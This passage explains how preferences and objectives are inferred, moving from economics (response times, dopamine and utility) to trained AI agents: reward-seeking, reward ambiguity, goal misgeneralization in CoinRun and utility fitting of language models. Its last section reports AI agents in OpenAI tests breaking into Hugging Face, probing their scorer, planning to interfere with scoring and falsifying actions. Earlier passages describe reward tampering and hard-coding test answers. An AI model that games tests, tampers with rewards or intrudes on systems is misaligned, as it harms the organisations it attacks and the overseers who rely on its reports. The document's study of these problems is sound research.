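This matters for economists who use happiness surveys to price things that nobody buys directly. Suppose a quieter street raises reported happiness as much as an extra $2,000 a year does. If money affects people's choices more than it affects their happiness, they would pay less than $2,000 a year for the quiet. Similarly, players' stated satisfaction with the outcomes of a game may understate how much they want the money.

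The respondents made hypothetical choices and predicted how happy they would be, so the figures might be different for real decisions. But the comparison shows why reports need calibration. We can measure how happy someone expects to be without observing her choices, but we need to know what she would choose to tell how closely her expected happiness matches her preferences.

### Why close decisions take longer

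People are usually slower to choose between options they like about equally. Psychologists first found this pattern in tasks with correct answers. For example, people take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together. The same pattern appears when people choose between colours, gambles, or payments due at different times.

One explanation is that the brain accumulates noisy evidence about which of two options is better, and the person chooses once the evidence for one is strong enough. If one option is much better, most of the evidence favours it and the person decides quickly. If the two are almost equally good, the evidence favours first one and then the other, so the decision takes longer. People can therefore spend the most time on the decisions that matter least to them.

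Unlike a single choice, response times can therefore indicate how strongly someone prefers one option. This is especially useful when she chooses differently on different occasions.

Suppose a woman often chooses between an apple and a pear, and takes the apple 60 percent of the time. Let *D* be the apple's utility minus the pear's at the moment she chooses. *D* varies from day to day, and she takes the apple whenever it is positive. It is tempting to conclude that she likes apples more on average. But if *D* is 1 on the days she takes the apple and −2 on the days she takes the pear, its average is

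0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2,

so on average the pear has the higher utility. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that the random variation in utility is symmetric, but nobody can check this by looking at choices alone.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that response times can replace this assumption. If larger differences in utility lead to faster choices, this woman should take the pear quickly and the apple slowly. If she takes the pear more slowly than the apple, we can rule out this explanation.

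They conclude that she prefers the apple if, at every time limit, she has chosen the apple within that limit at least as often as the pear. Suppose that, out of 100 choices, she takes the apple 20 times and the pear 10 times within one second, 45 and 25 times within two seconds, and 60 and 40 times in total. The condition is met if she has also chosen the apple at least as often at every other limit. It would not be met if she took the pear 25 times and the apple only five times within the first second, even with the same totals.

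To see why the condition works, we can write the average of *D* as

average of *D* = ∫₀^∞ [Pr(*D* > *v*) − Pr(*D* < −*v*)] d*v*.

For each size *v*, the bracket compares how often the apple is better by more than *v* with how often the pear is. Larger differences in utility lead to faster choices, so the choices made within a given time are those where the difference exceeded a certain size. If she chooses the apple at least as often as the pear within every time limit, the bracket is never negative, so the average is not negative either. We can conclude this without knowing how many seconds correspond to a given difference in utility.

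The condition can also prevent a mistake without revealing a preference. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20, and her attitude to risk varies. She takes the sure payment 60 percent of the time, but its utility exceeds the gamble's by at most 0.83, while the gamble's utility can be higher by up to 2.31. On average, the gamble's utility is slightly higher. An observer who assumed symmetry would wrongly conclude that she prefers the sure payment. If he also had response times, he would see that her fastest choices were all for the gamble, so he could not draw that conclusion. He could not conclude that she prefers the gamble either, because she chooses it less often.

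### Predicting choices that nobody has observed

If we do assume that the variation is symmetric, response times can help to predict choices between options that a person has never compared directly. Suppose she usually chooses a holiday in Zurich over one in Xanten, and over one in York. If she prefers Zurich to Xanten only slightly, but Zurich to York strongly, she must prefer Xanten to York.

To compare the margins, let *m* be Zurich's average advantage over Xanten and *p* the probability that she chooses Zurich. Because the advantage is distributed symmetrically around *m*, it is as likely to be above 2*m* as below zero, which has probability 1 − *p*. Choices with an advantage above 2*m* therefore make up a fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* of all her choices of Zurich. These are also her fastest choices of Zurich, so the time within which she makes that fraction is the time she takes when the advantage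 is exactly 2*m*. The longer that time is, the smaller the average advantage.

For example, suppose she chooses Zurich over Xanten 80 percent of the time and over York 75 percent of the time. The relevant fractions are a quarter and a third. If the fastest quarter of her choices of Zurich over Xanten take up to 1.5 seconds, and the fastest third of her choices of Zurich over York take up to 1 second, then Zurich's advantage over Xanten is smaller than its advantage over York. We should therefore predict that she will usually choose Xanten over York. We would have predicted the opposite from her choice frequencies alone if we had assumed that choices were equally noisy in both comparisons.

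The later version of *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) applies these tools to data and reports "remarkable prediction accuracy".

### Assumptions behind the response-time method

The response-time method does not require a particular pattern of random variation, but it assumes that the variation averages to zero and that a person chooses whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. It therefore cannot separate her goals from her competence. Someone who always chose the worse option, and chose faster when it was much worse, would produce the same data.

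The method also assumes that a larger difference in utility always leads to a faster choice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the method still works with some extra noise in the timing, if the noise is independent and does not systematically reverse this relationship. But impulses can distort response times. A person who grabs the pear out of habit may choose it quickly without strongly preferring it.

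Evidence linking response speed to utility often comes from choices as well. In the studies of gambles and delayed payments, researchers estimated utilities from choices using a standard assumption about noise, then found that people chose faster when the estimated utilities were further apart. Tasks with correct answers provide independent support, but only if we assume that preferences work the same way.

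Researchers have also estimated preferences from response times alone. Suppose someone chooses between $10 today and various larger sums next month, and is slowest when the later sum is $14. She is probably close to indifferent at $14. But her response times do not show whether she would take $10 today or $20 next month, because a strong preference for either option would make her quick. To infer her choice from response times alone, we would have to assume non-satiation, meaning that she prefers more money to less.

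In a game, how quickly a player chooses also depends on her beliefs. If she is slow to choose in the stag hunt, the two options probably have similar expected utilities for her, but neither her response times nor her choices can separate her attitude to risk from her beliefs about the other hunter.

### Dopamine and the utility of juice

Some neurons that release the chemical dopamine become more active when an animal receives a better reward than it expected. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, tested whether these responses depend on the physical size of the reward or on its utility.

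Researchers began by estimating utility functions for two monkeys from their choices between gambles and guaranteed amounts of juice. The monkeys took risks when the amounts were small and avoided them when the amounts were larger. Their utility functions therefore became steeper and then flatter as the amount of juice increased. The functions also predicted how much guaranteed juice a monkey would treat as equivalent to gambles not used in the estimates, which suggests that their shape was meaningful.

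If dopamine responses depend on utility, the same amount of unexpected extra juice should produce a larger response where the utility function is steeper. The recordings fitted this prediction, since responses to rewards followed the curved utility functions instead of rising in proportion to the amount of juice.

The result depends on the monkeys' choices because neural recordings are not measured in units of utility. Suppose the researchers had recorded only the neurons and found that the response to extra juice weakened as the amounts grew. The monkeys might have valued each extra drop less, or the neurons might have been close to their maximum firing rate. The choices allowed the researchers to judge which explanation was more likely. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* likewise first explains how to estimate the subjective value of a reward from choices, then compares neural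 responses with those estimates.

Once researchers have calibrated the responses this way, they could use them to predict a monkey's future choices. But the experiment does not test the monotonic link, because each utility function depended only on the monkey's own juice.

### The dispute over evidence other than choices

*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) argues that evidence from psychology and neuroscience cannot refute economic models, because the models predict choices and do not describe the brain. Gul and Pesendorfer do not reject psychology altogether. In a passage quoted in the blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), they say that economists commonly use psychological insights as inspiration for models.

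A 2006 Econlib commentary compares Gul and Pesendorfer's argument to dismissing a claim that a study of cats has disproved a theorem about prime numbers. It accepts this logic but objects that they come close to making economics a separate subject by definition.

Gul and Pesendorfer's argument is persuasive when a model already predicts choices well. If a utility function correctly predicts what a monkey will drink, a neuron whose activity doesn't match the function does not make those predictions wrong. The argument is less persuasive when several utility functions fit the choices we have seen but predict different future choices. Response times can then help an economist decide between them, even if she is interested only in choices. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that new choices must still confirm the prediction. That would make choices the final test of a model, but other evidence would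 still be useful.

*How mindless is standard economics really?* also objects that economists already use evidence other than choices, because their theories have content that no general procedure for observing choices can reveal. The stag hunt seems to be one example. A hunter's choices don't show whether she would rather both hunters pursued the deer or both pursued hares, but we can ask her.

The choices of the man with two toasters might fit a utility function perfectly, but most people would still want to warn him about the shock. Whether the function is wrong depends on whether utility is supposed to summarise his choices or measure what is good for him, and more data would not settle that.

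### When several measures agree

These measures are all imperfect, but their errors may have different causes. A player may exaggerate her generosity when she answers a question, press a button too quickly because she is bored, or choose badly because she is confused. If her answers, response times and choices all suggest the same preference, any one of these errors is less likely to explain the result. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin make a similar point about reports and physical signs of pleasure, and suggest using what the measures have in common to define experienced utility.

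We can even estimate how accurate each measure is without knowing the true values. Suppose three measures each depend on the same hidden quantity plus an error, and the errors are unrelated. The correlation between any two measures is then the product of their correlations with the hidden quantity. If the correlations are 0.48 between the first and second measures, 0.40 between the first and third, and 0.30 between the second and third, the first measure's correlation with the hidden quantity is

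√(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8.

The same calculation gives 0.6 for the second measure and 0.5 for the third.

The calculation is wrong if the measures share an error. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe a study in which colonoscopy patients and their doctors rated the patients' overall discomfort. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.67, but both groups largely ignored how long the examination had lasted, so the correlation does not show that either group judged the total amount of pain correctly.

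Agreement between measures is also weaker evidence if researchers used one to calibrate the other. If they try many ways of converting brain activity into utility and keep the one that best fits a person's choices, a good fit to those choices is unsurprising.

Even when the errors are unrelated, the hidden quantity may not be utility. It could be how pleasant a person expects an outcome to be, which predicts her choices well but leaves out her sense of purpose or duty. It could also be her understanding of the rules. A player who wrongly thinks that contributing to a public fund will earn her more money may contribute quickly, report that she is satisfied, and contribute again in the next round. All three measures would agree because they reflect the same misunderstanding.

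## Trained agents: a known reward and an unknown objective

People come to an experiment with preferences that the experimenter did not choose and cannot observe directly. By contrast, the designers of a computer program that learns to play a game write its *reward function*, which assigns a number to whatever may happen. A training process then adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. The designers therefore know the program's payoffs exactly, but they still have to infer its *objective*, meaning whatever its choices are directed at.

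This way of training is called *reinforcement learning*. At each step the program, or *agent*, observes its situation, takes an action and gets a reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total for a sequence of rewards *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on is

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher total on average.

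Suppose a woman trains a cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and each press gives it a reward. The robot cannot reach the button during training. At least three objectives would make it behave in the same way there, but they lead to different behaviour elsewhere:

| Objective | During training | If it can reach the button | If it can reach the button, but pressing gives no reward |
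|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish in the bin | Bins rubbish | Bins rubbish | Bins rubbish |
| A pressed button | Bins rubbish | Presses the button | Presses the button |
| Reward | Bins rubbish | Presses the button | Looks for another source of reward |

All three robots earn the same reward in training, so the record of rewards cannot show which one she has.

### Why training on a reward may not produce a reward seeker

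In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward will probably not be the main objective of agents trained this way. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

Turner's argument starts with the training algorithm, which strengthens the computations that led to a reward, making them more likely to recur in similar situations. If the robot binned a can because it recognised the can and reached for it, training strengthens the recognising and the reaching. It strengthens a pursuit of reward only if something like that was already influencing the robot's choices. He compares this to a robot that works in a room with blue walls. The walls are present whenever it gets a reward, but we would not expect it to start binning rubbish in order to see them.

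Turner argues that training need not produce agents that seek reward, even though it selects for agents that get a lot of it. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If reward and binned rubbish always occur together, a robot that pursues binned rubbish scores as well as one that pursues reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic success without producing people who aim at it. The evolutionary models discussed earlier have the same limitation, since selection by payoff cannot separate types that behave alike.

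Another objection relies on theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms will eventually find an optimal policy. Turner answers that the theorems' conditions do not hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. An agent that never tries the button may never learn to press it, however much reward pressing it would bring.

Turner also considers an agent that already pursues binned rubbish and understands how its training works. This agent could foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button again, and that it would then bin less rubbish. It would therefore have a reason not to press the button.

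### Why training might favour reward seekers

The first of these arguments depends on what the agent is like when training begins. Language models learn to predict large amounts of text before they start reinforcement learning, and some of that text is about reward, so reinforcement learning could from the start strengthen a tendency to think about reward. In a follow-up essay, Turner says he failed to appreciate this in 2022 and now thinks reward seeking is more likely than he did then. Models may also have picked up the stereotype that clever AI systems always seek reward, and may act accordingly.

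A broad range of tasks could have a similar effect. If an agent trains on both mazes and sonnets, a tendency to pursue solved mazes helps it only with the mazes, while a tendency to pursue reward helps it with both. Turner raised this possibility and replied that training equally favours agents that simply do each rewarded task. His reply is a reason to think reward seeking is not inevitable, but it does not show that reward seeking is unlikely.

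Whether an agent pursues reward may also depend on the type of algorithm. Turner's essay mainly concerns algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world that the agent could plan with. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly calculates which actions will bring the most reward, would pursue reward. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions the objection that reward is the objective for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle it.

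Experiments have not yet settled the question. Turner cites one in which the AI company Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong, general tendency to tamper with rewards, at least in that model. But an agent could also pursue reward by choosing the permitted action that brings the most reward, and Turner acknowledges that researchers do not know how to test for this reliably.

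Language models often earn reward in ways their designers did not intend. For example, a model may write the expected test answers into a program's code instead of making the program work. Turner calls this *specification gaming* and distinguishes it from pursuing reward for its own sake. A model that games its tests could be pursuing reward or passed tests, just as the robot could be pursuing binned rubbish.

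To test whether a model optimises reward, Turner proposes giving it a clear choice between completing the task and getting more reward without completing it. He would count the model as a reward optimiser if it chose the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks, tried to influence the reward signal itself, and had learned to do so from ordinary training rather than from instructions to maximise reward. Like offering Row choices that change Column's money but not her own, this test separates two things that usually go together.

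### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means searching for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. Engineers can use such methods to learn what a human expert is trying to achieve, and we can also use them to investigate what a trained agent pursues.

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with three squares, called Start, Middle and End. At each step it can stay where it is or move one square to the right, and the game is over when it reaches End. It always moves right. If γ is 0.9, each of the following reward functions makes this policy optimal:

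| Action | Only End pays | Getting halfway pays too | Nothing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from Start to Middle | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Move from Middle to End | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Stay at Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at Middle | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the last column, every policy earns zero, so every policy is optimal, including this one. The same problem arose with shoppers, because a constant utility function fits any list of purchases. We can rule out the zero reward by assuming that the agent takes each of its optimal actions at least some of the time. An agent with nothing to gain by moving would then sometimes stay where it was.

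The middle column is harder to rule out. It comes from the first by a method called *potential shaping*. We assign a number Φ to each state, here 5 for Middle and 0 for the other two, and calculate

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state).

An agent that moves right twice from Start earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 with the old rewards and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 with the new ones. From Middle, moving right is worth 10 with the old rewards and 5 with the new ones. Waiting one step before moving right is worth 9 and 4 respectively, so moving at once is better by 1 in both cases.

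This works for any choice of Φ, if Φ is zero wherever the game ends. Writing *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on for the states the agent passes through, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + … = −Φ(*s*₀).

Everything cancels except the first state's number, which the agent cannot change, so its best actions stay the same. We saw a similar result for games, where adding a constant to a player's utilities does not change her best responses, even if the constant differs for each of the other player's strategies. Someone watching the agent in the corridor cannot tell whether it also values getting halfway or only values reaching the end.

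### When the ambiguity matters

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what remains unknown about an agent's reward after an observer has seen unlimited data of a given kind. If the agent behaves optimally and takes each optimal action some of the time, the observer learns only which actions are best in each state. The corridor agent's behaviour would fit either a reward of 1,000 for reaching End or a reward of 1 for every move to the right.

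An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more, because the frequency of its mistakes can show how much better one action is than another. Researchers often assume that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably it picks the better action. If β is 1 and only End gives a reward, moving right from Middle has a value of 10 and staying has a value of 9, so the agent moves right 73 percent of the time. If the reward at End were 20 instead, the difference would be 2 and the agent would move right 88 percent of the time.

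Skalse and colleagues prove that an observer who knows β can identify the reward function except for potential shaping and a second kind of change, discussed below, involving outcomes that depend on chance. An observer who does not know β also cannot distinguish an agent from another with twice the rewards and half the β. This is a mild case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating goals from competence.

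The same reasoning applies when people compare two examples of behaviour and say which is better. Error-free comparisons reveal only how the examples rank, but comparisons with this kind of random error also reveal the size of the differences, because people make more mistakes when two examples are close in quality.

Ambiguity is harmless if every remaining reward function leads to the same result for the purpose at hand. For example, someone who wants a second agent to walk down the same corridor can use either of the first two columns of the table. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment they came from. An important exception is error-free comparisons when outcomes depend on chance, because knowing the order of outcomes is not enough to rank lotteries over them.

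Problems arise when the environment changes. Suppose an agent can press a switch that turns on either a green or a red light, or take an alternative that we know is worth 4 to it. The lights are equally likely, and the agent presses the switch. Here are three of the reward functions that would explain this, with the average reward from pressing the switch in two other environments as well:

| Reward for green and for red | Green 50% likely | Green 90% likely | Green 10% likely |
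|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 and 10 | 5 | 1 | 9 |

No amount of data from the first environment can separate these explanations, because behaviour there depends only on the average. But they imply different behaviour when the chances change. An agent that presses the switch when green is 90 percent likely, and takes the alternative when green is 10 percent likely, fits only the first row.

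Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards can depend on an action's outcome, a reward function that fits all the data from one environment may assign any average value to actions whose outcome probabilities differ in another. Data from the first environment therefore can't guarantee good predictions in the second. They suggest combining data from several environments, as in the example, because most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguity about the reward.

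These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real demonstrations are rarely either optimal or mistaken in exactly the way the formula requires.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's objective can differ from its reward even when the reward function is correct. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the level was different each time, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

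The agent learned to avoid the obstacles and reach the coin. When Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places, the agent still competently reached the end of the level but usually ignored the coin. In training, an agent trying to get the coin would have earned exactly the same reward as one trying to reach the end. The corridor agent's reward for reaching End and its reward for every move to the right are a similar pair.

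The agent was not completely indifferent to the coin, since it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), suggests that its own agent may have had a similar small advantage simply because it had become better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Varying the coin's position in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Both results fit the idea that data from more varied environments rules out more objectives. Variety helped more slowly in a maze where the agent had to find some cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept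 using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent had to open chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so finding keys was the hard part. When Langosco and colleagues made keys twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Keys had been a means to a reward in training, and they still influenced the agent's choices when extra keys led to no reward.

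A description such as "go to the end" is only one explanation of the agent's behaviour. The agent might have been moving right, or heading for the wall behind the coin. To distinguish between these, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time. This rules out stopping at the wall as the objective, but other descriptions could still fit its behaviour, including habits that involve no objective.

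They also proposed measuring whether behaviour is directed at a goal by comparing how likely it would be for an agent pursuing one of many possible goals with how likely it would be for a device following fixed rules. Under this measure, an agent in a small grid that reliably went to where the goal used to be had a probability above 99.9 percent of being goal-directed. One that got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of about 7 percent. The researcher must assign probabilities to the goals and rules in advance, which Langosco and colleagues say is hard to do usefully, and the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

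### Looking inside the agent

Researchers can also examine the inside of a program far more easily than they can record a monkey's neurons. The CoinRun agent consisted of an *actor*, which chose its actions, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward was still to come. These estimates helped to train the actor.

Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. This supports what the agent's behaviour suggested, using evidence other than its choices.

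But the actor and the critic had learned different things from the same rewards, and the critic's estimates would have been a poor guide to what the agent did next. When the wall was permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through it. An observer who treated these estimates as the agent's utilities would have predicted that the agent would stop there or come back, but it never did.

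We therefore have to know that an internal number guides the agent's choices before we can interpret it as a utility. The designers had labelled this part of the program and knew its purpose, but it was still misleading on this point. Only the agent's behaviour in a new situation revealed the mistake. The earlier example of Alice's poker hand raised a similar difficulty.

### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

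Language models can answer questions about what they prefer, so researchers can study them much as Healy studied his subjects. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a consistent utility function fits models' stated choices across many scenarios. It reports that more capable models make more coherent choices.

One such test uses the formula for random mistakes. Suppose a model chooses outcome A over B 73 percent of the time, and B over C 73 percent of the time. If β is 1, A's utility is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, so the model should choose A over C about 88 percent of the time. If it did so only 60 percent of the time, no single set of utilities would fit all three results.

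Passing many tests like this would be good evidence that the answers have a stable structure. *Utility Engineering* asks whether models merely parrot opinions or have coherent values that shape their decisions. Coherent answers alone cannot settle this, because a model that imitated one consistent person would also give them. To show that a model's values shape its decisions, we would have to predict what it does when carrying out a task, not only what it says it would choose.

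The answers may also depend on how researchers word the questions. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90 percent of the time when the question mentions A first, but only 40 percent of the time when it mentions B first. The average is 65 percent, which looks like a mild preference for A, even though the model usually chooses B when B is mentioned first. Averaging is reasonable if the order is just a distraction, but researchers have to assume that it is.

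Some other wording changes are harder to classify. If a model answers differently when a question describes the same result as a loss instead of a missed gain, it may be making a mistake, or the two descriptions may count as different outcomes in its choices. Economists faced the same problem with the polite guest who would not take the last apple. A utility function fitted to the answers depends on which descriptions the researcher treats as equivalent.

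### Inferring motives from agents' records

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This *chain of thought* is often ambiguous about their objectives, even though it seems to offer a more direct view of them. In Turner's example, a model writes that it should do something to get higher reward. The model may be pursuing reward for its own sake or for some other purpose, using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems reason in the texts it learned from.

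In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and investigators had to interpret records like these. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

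The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want information about the program that scored their tasks, and were less interested in stealing answers. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so legitimate solutions would have helped them little. They had also worked out how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success. They kept going because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way.

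As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not set up any such check. An observer who assumed that the agents' beliefs were correct would therefore have had trouble explaining why they did not just submit the codes. The chains of thought provided separate evidence of what the agents believed, which choices alone often cannot provide.

The records are less clear about whether each agent was pursuing its own score. Some agents ran experiments that could have ruined their own tasks but would give the others useful information. This looks like a sacrifice, but other agents deliberately recruited those with little left to lose. One agent had planned to leave behind a script that would interfere with the scoring process, but removed it after estimating that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit.

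Even an agent that cared only about its score would not necessarily be pursuing reward, because the score came from a test and agents get reward in training. The agents may have treated the two alike, or training may have given them a more general tendency to pass any test they faced. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, although one researcher mentioned that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

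There was also too much evidence for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents made errors and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified, though all the cases METR found were small experiments.

Shortly before the investigation, METR called on AI companies to find out what motives lie behind such incidents and how training produces them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators could have learned more about these motives by testing the same model in new situations, such as offering it either a passing score for an unsolved task or a solved task with no score. They could not test the model behind about 95 percent of the agents,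 because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
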